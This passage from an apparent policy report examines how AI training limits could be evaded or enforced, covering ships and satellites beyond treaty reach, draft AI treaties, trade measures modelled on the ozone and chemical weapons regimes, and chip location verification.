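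Britain's version took effect in August 1967 and drove most of the stations off the air. Radio Caroline kept broadcasting from ships for another two decades, partly because foreigners could supply a station from countries without such a law. France joined the agreement in 1968 and Germany in 1970, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts transmitted from stations*. The Netherlands, a convenient supply base, did not ban supplying the stations until 1974.

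### Jurisdiction in orbit

No state may claim territory in space, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise it. A satellite is therefore legally closer to a ship than to a platform on an unclaimed island.

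Operators have less freedom to choose where to register a satellite than a ship. Under a 1975 convention, only a "launching state" may register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility. A company could still set up in a small country and persuade its government to arrange a launch and register the satellite. Something similar has happened with radio frequencies, which operators reserve through a national government. In 2021 Rwanda filed to reserve frequencies for about 327,000 satellites for a venture founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler.

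Such a company would still need a rocket, and few countries have one that could lift a data centre. The United States requires a licence for any launch from its territory and for launches by American companies anywhere, and it reviews the cargo. A satellite is hard to board once it is in orbit, but its operator has offices and control stations on the ground.

The US government has jurisdiction over American satellites and their operators, but it might need a new rule to regulate the rental of computing time on one to a Chinese company. US export rules don't treat launching an item into space as an export, so the November 2026 rule on rented chips may not apply to such a rental.

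### Capacity in late 2026

In 2000 Lackey told *Wired* that within ten years HavenCo would have servers on ships, on the moon and on satellites. The first serious attempts to put servers in orbit came 25 years later. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. It raised $250 million the following August (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*). Google announced its Suncatcher project in November 2025 and planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027.

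SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to a notice from the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026). The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. On 1 December Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

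The investor site Live Trading News puts the capacity of the full constellation at 175 gigawatts, or 175 kilowatts per satellite (Heffernan, 2026, *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*). *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long. Satellites this powerful need large solar panels, and they also need large radiators because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it.

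Floating data centres use more familiar technology. Nautilus opened one on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy company Kinetics announced in 2025 that they would convert a ship into a data centre and aimed to open it in 2027. Both designs keep the vessel in port, where the coastal state has full jurisdiction.

The table compares these projects with ByteDance's cluster in Southeast Asia, assuming that Oracle built all 250,000 B300s in the forecast and that each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking.

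| Project | Stage | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's first satellite | Launched November 2025 | Up to 0.7 kilowatts for its one AI chip |
| One Starmind satellite | Licensed November 2026 | About 175 kilowatts |
| Nautilus barge | Opened 2021 | About 7 megawatts |
| Mitsui and Kinetics ship | Planned for 2027 | 20 to 73 megawatts |
| Oracle cluster used by ByteDance | Forecast for summer 2026 | About 500 megawatts |

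Starcloud's single H100 would take about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching the Oracle cluster would require nearly 2,900 Starmind satellites, with links fast enough to train one model across them.

Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects SpaceX to launch a pilot fleet of orbital computing satellites at most. SpaceX needs to launch only one satellite by November 2033 to meet the first deadline in its licence. It says its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches annually, but US authorities have approved or cleared only about 145 Starship launches a year. In four independent models, orbital computing costs roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as computing on land. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but SpaceX has also warned investors that orbital computing is unproven and may never be profitable, according to a Reuters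 report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

A ship is a more realistic way to avoid a training limit in the next few years than a data center in orbit. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 20 megawatts would power some 14,000 H100s. They could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days.

### A training ship outside a treaty

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in a member state puts 14,000 H100s on a ship that flies the flag of a non-party state. The ship takes on fuel and spare parts in another member's port, sails more than 200 nautical miles from any coast and starts a run.

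| Link | Does it still apply? | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the work | Only for the flag state, which is outside the treaty | Ask the flag state to act or to permit boarding |
| Ownership or headquarters | Yes | Order the company to stop, fine it and prosecute its managers |
| Nationality of persons | Yes, if the law covers nationals abroad | Prosecute engineers and crew when they return |
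| Origin of chips | Yes, for the United States | Require licences for the chips and spare parts |
| Supply of a service | Yes, in the member's port | Refuse fuel, repairs and port entry |
| Sale into a market | Only once the company offers the model there | Exclude the model |
| Source of money | Yes, if lenders or insurers are in member states | Forbid them to finance or insure the ship |

The company's home government has the most power, because a foreign flag doesn't exempt the company or its managers from their own country's law. The United States could use its control over foreign-made chips only if its rules required a licence for this buyer or use, and the current rules mainly concern China.

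A member state that refused to refuel the ship in port would probably prevent the next run but not the one under way. Diesel generators burn about 0.2 tonnes of fuel per megawatt-hour, so a 20-megawatt ship would need nearly 100 tonnes a day, or about 1,900 tonnes for the whole run. Large cargo ships can carry more than that.

Arresting the ship when it returned to port could be unlawful. Italy had the Panamanian tanker *Norstar* arrested in a Spanish port for allegedly evading tax on fuel that it sold to yachts on the high seas. ITLOS ruled against Italy in 2019. It found that refuelling at sea was part of the freedom of navigation, as its president recalls in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (ITLOS, 2026). The flag state of a ship used to train AI could make a similar claim, although it is unclear whether computing at sea counts as navigation. A port state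 would run less legal risk if it followed the pirate-radio agreement and punished local suppliers.

The company could remove several links by selling the ship to an independent foreign owner, hiring crew and engineers from non-party states, and refuelling in those states. Treaty members would then rely mainly on chip controls, access to their markets and pressure on the flag state. Small registries often give way to such pressure. Since 2004, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have had agreements that let the United States ask to board their ships if it suspects them of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Treaty members could seek similar agreements for training ships.

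A developer with a cooperative flag state might do better to ask the same government for a site on land. Electricity would usually be cheaper there, repairs would be easier, and foreign officials could not enter without permission. A ship makes more sense if the country has no spare power, or if the developer expects the government to withdraw its support.

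## Proposed AI treaties and the states that stay outside them

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cap training. Researchers have drafted agreements that would cap it, but these would not bind states that don't join. The German army exploited the same weakness in the 1920s. The drafts deal with outsiders mainly by withholding chips and trade.

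### The MIRI draft

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council, and either could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would start well below the current frontier, since DeepSeek's V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024.

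Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a site declared to the treaty's technical body. Within 120 days, each member would submit a register listing these chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. The researchers chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

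The draft treats members and non-parties differently in most respects.

| Matter | Members | Non-party states |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Normally approved, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Buying machines that make AI chips | Only if the United States and China agree | Normally refused |
| Buying other advanced chips | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation |
| Renting chips located in a member state | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed under monitoring, though members could ban it later |
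| Inspections of suspected sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours | No duty to admit inspectors |
| Sabotage or military action against a project | Possible as a last resort | Possible as a last resort |

The export clauses would work against an unwilling outsider, because a member can refuse to sell it chips whether or not it agrees. Inspection would not work, because the treaty's inspectors, like the Allied control commissions in Germany, would have no right to enter a non-party state. Members would have to rely on their intelligence services. The draft encourages them to help each other watch non-parties but does not require it.

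A state outside the treaty could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with just under 1,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. The limit is therefore too low for members to be confident of catching every violation in an uncooperative country, and the draft depends heavily on keeping chips out of such countries.

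The draft's clauses on members' own people and companies may not cover what they do abroad. Each member must stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limits, but the draft has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to apply criminal law to nationals everywhere. If an American engineer moved to a non-party state and ran a large training job there, the United States could argue that it had no duty to act. It could argue the same about an American company's foreign subsidiary.

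Another article forbids members to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research. According to the commentary, this covers a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. But the article concerns research, such as new training methods, and a developer could argue that a large training run using known methods involved no research. The drafters could close most of this gap by copying a sentence from the Chemical Weapons Convention and adding a duty on parent companies like the one in the US outbound investment rules.

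Article XII, the most drastic part of the draft, allows a member to sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware if sanctions and diplomacy fail, whether the project is in a member state or outside the agreement. Members promise not to treat such action as aggression, but that promise does not bind non-members, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never agreed to it. The attacker would still need a justification under the UN Charter, and the draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51. That right applies to an armed attack, and lawyers who accept earlier action usually require an attack to be imminent. It would be hard to classify a training run as either an armed attack or an imminent one.

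A state could also join, acquire chips and then leave. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to leave would probably ignore these terms, as the researchers recognise when they discuss North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips.

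### Certifying countries instead of companies

An earlier proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), relies on trade restrictions and does not mention force. It would create an international organisation to certify whether a country regulates AI adequately. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries, and the organisation could require countries to adopt both measures to be certified.

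Under the proposal, a government that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. This condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would usually prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a violator. But if a very large market left, other countries might find it cheaper to leave too than to stop trading with it.

One version of the standards would require licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a company from an uncertified country could not rent chips in a certified one. Small countries could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, which would make it easier for a country like Malaysia to join without first building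 an expert regulator. The proposal leaves out AI built under the direct authority of a state for purposes such as defence and intelligence, so a developer could avoid the standards by working for a host country's army.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can keep airlines from countries that don't out of the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues cite its finding that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

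World trade law probably permits such restrictions if governments apply them fairly, because it has exceptions for protecting life and for national security. In a close precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a ban of this type could be lawful but found that the United States had applied it unfairly to some countries. It upheld a revised version in 2001. An AI ban would need the same care, particularly if it excluded the products of the members' main competitors.

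Customs officers would find it harder to tell which goods to stop. They can identify a crate of chips, but a car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car. The import ban would work best on direct sales of models and AI services, which regulators can trace to a developer.

### How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties treated outsiders

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Article 4 required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties from 1990. As amended, it also banned exports to non-parties from 1993, and members agreed to stop importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party was exempt from the restrictions if it showed that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

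Article 4 also required members to consider banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible. A product designed with an uncertified AI model presents the same difficulty, because the finished product may show no sign of how it was made.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Trade measures seem to have helped persuade countries that exported manufactured goods to join. South Korea, which sold cars, refrigerators and electronics abroad, joined in 1992 and is the usual example. Taiwan couldn't join because of its political status, but it adopted the controls anyway. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement with Taiwan on AI, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

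Countries also had incentives other than trade to join. China and India refused to join until members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' compliance costs. The initial fund was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes for CFCs, which made joining cheaper. It is therefore uncertain how many countries would have joined without Article 4.

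The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade according to how dangerous a chemical is. Members may never transfer the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents, to a non-party. Since April 2000 the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group. This group includes thiodiglycol, which Frans van Anraat sold to Iraq. To sell a non-party chemicals from a third group, which have large commercial uses, an exporter needs a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the buyer will use them.

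The prospect of these restrictions influenced the United States' decision to ratify the convention. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and lobbied the Senate to approve ratification. The Senate did so on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. Membership has since risen from 87 states to 193. Egypt, Israel and North Korea remained outside for security reasons that outweighed the lost trade. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

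A broader 2022 review of 224 treaty studies, by Hoffman and colleagues, offers limited support for trade measures. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Trager and colleagues cite it as evidence that treaties tied to trade work better, but the clearest successes were treaties that were themselves about trade and finance, which governments may obey because they want the trade. The review also found that enforcement provisions could help treaties in other fields, but it did not test the combination of export bans and import restrictions proposed for an AI treaty.

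Countries that want data centres for investment and jobs would probably join a chip treaty led by the United States and China, just as exporters joined the ozone agreement. A government that wants a powerful model for its own security would be more likely to stay out, so members would need to know whether chips were reaching it.

### Checking where a chip is

The simplest tool is a chip registry. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner must report a sale or move. But a smuggler will not report a sale to a forbidden buyer. Inspectors can check that the listed chips are at their registered locations, but they cannot check every site at once.

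Regulators could also measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed up the light to make it seem closer.

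If an operator's chips are in Johor, as it claims, they could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and usually more because cables bend and equipment adds delay. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls timing responses this way the most promising approach because the result is hard to fake, and recommends combining it with a registry.

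The method is much less precise than satellite navigation. It could not distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, although this matters little for US controls, which treat both as China. It also needs trusted servers fairly close to each approved site. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another machine can respond in its place. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled or just unplugged by its owner, and someone would have to check in person to find out.

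Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check for diverted AI chips, including video inspections and inventory software. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview that only physical inspections and signal delay met all their criteria (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up.

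A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A treaty that capped training would therefore also need checks on how chips are used. Scher and colleagues propose inspectors and power measurements. In some cases they also propose slow connections between chips, which would allow a finished model to run but make large-scale training impractical. They expect secure monitoring built into chips to take another two to five years to develop.

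Nvidia has built part of the technology for verifying where chips are. Its software estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching the company's servers, and was to be available first on Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia presents the service mainly as a way for customers to monitor the health of their machines and describes it as optional, so a smuggler could leave it uninstalled.

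The Chip Security Act, a US bill from May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 18 November Congress was still negotiating the provision and expected to release a final text in December, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

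The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent abroad. Signal delay is one option, but inspections or company declarations could also be enough. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. An operator that knows the date can move its chips before the inspectors arrive.

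In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but it already sells software that does something similar, so Foster's account is plausible.

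### Whether limits only push development abroad

Opponents of AI limits often argue that developers would go elsewhere. They are right only if developers can move the work, some country will accept it, moving costs less than obeying, and no government that objects can reach them.

Developers can move data, code and weights in hours, but they also need chips at the destination. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Chinese companies are building a separate supply chain, but a treaty that included China would cover it too.

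Existing computing power is concentrated in two countries. In a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China about 15%. If these shares are roughly right, a limit that applied only in the United States would leave a quarter of capacity uncovered, and one that applied in both countries would leave a tenth. The dataset covers only part of the world's machines and predates much recent building in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. American companies also operate many of the largest data centres abroad.

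Whether a country outside a US-Chinese treaty could host a training run depends largely on the run's size. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would need about 290,000 H100s, which would cost around $9 billion and use about 400 megawatts of electricity. Few of these countries could host it, and none could easily hide it. Many could host the 1,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training methods keep improving, smaller runs will produce more capable models, and this gap in the treaty will become more serious.

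Host governments have often welcomed restricted work until it threatened something they valued more, as Zaire and Malaysia did. A host that shares the developer's hostility to the treaty's leaders would be less likely to end the work, but those leaders would be especially unwilling to sell it chips. China is the main exception because it could host restricted work and supply at least some of the chips itself, so a treaty without China would be much easier to escape.

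The best evidence on cost comes from environmental regulation. Economists have long studied whether strict rules drive polluting industries to countries with lax ones, known as pollution havens. A 1995 review by Jaffe and colleagues found little sign of this in American manufacturing. Later studies with better methods found an effect, though usually a modest one. Levinson and Taylor (2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, but for the average industry these costs explained only about 10% of the growth in trade. Hanna (2010) found that American clean-air rules led the multinational companies they affected to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by 9%.

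These averages may understate the risk for AI because training is unusually easy to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) showed that the industries with the highest pollution control costs also tend to be the hardest to move, which hides a larger effect on mobile industries. Battery recycling is one industry that moves easily. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, recyclers sent many more used car batteries to Mexico. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that low birth weight then became more common near the Mexican plants.

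A ban on large training runs would also give developers a stronger reason to leave than most environmental rules, which raise costs by a few per cent. But while the United States allowed the old batteries out and the recycled lead back in, treaty members could refuse to supply chips to a developer that moved and to buy its models. For a company that earns most of its revenue in member countries, moving might then cost more than obeying. A government laboratory, or a company that planned to use the model privately, would lose much less by moving.

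Moving beyond every government's reach is difficult, as Manus found after it left China. Even a ship or satellite used to train AI would have owners and suppliers on land. A developer could escape a treaty if its people settled permanently in a state that had not joined, it used chips that member states did not control, and it needed no money or customers from those states.

The argument that limits push AI development elsewhere is fairly strong against a limit that one country imposes only on its own territory. Under a treaty that included both the United States and China and controlled chip exports, the argument would apply mainly to smaller training runs and government-backed developers.

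### A moratorium bill with an export ban

A bill in the US Congress is an attempt to answer the displacement argument without a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). It would stop construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed laws to protect the public, workers and the environment from AI's harms.

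*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the bill would ban exports of computing hardware, including AI chips, to China and any other country without similar protections. Like the certification proposal, the ban would depend on a country's laws, but the United States alone would decide which countries qualify. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would at first apply to almost all of them.

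The export ban would make it much harder for American companies to build their next data centres in Canada or the Gulf. It would not remove chips already abroad, and a pause in construction would not by itself stop companies from training in existing American data centres. Other governments would also have reason to speed up their own chip industries if the ban lasted.

The bill had little chance of passing in 2026. PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed with a warning that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. He was concerned that Chinese developers would overtake American ones, which could happen even if no American company moved abroad.
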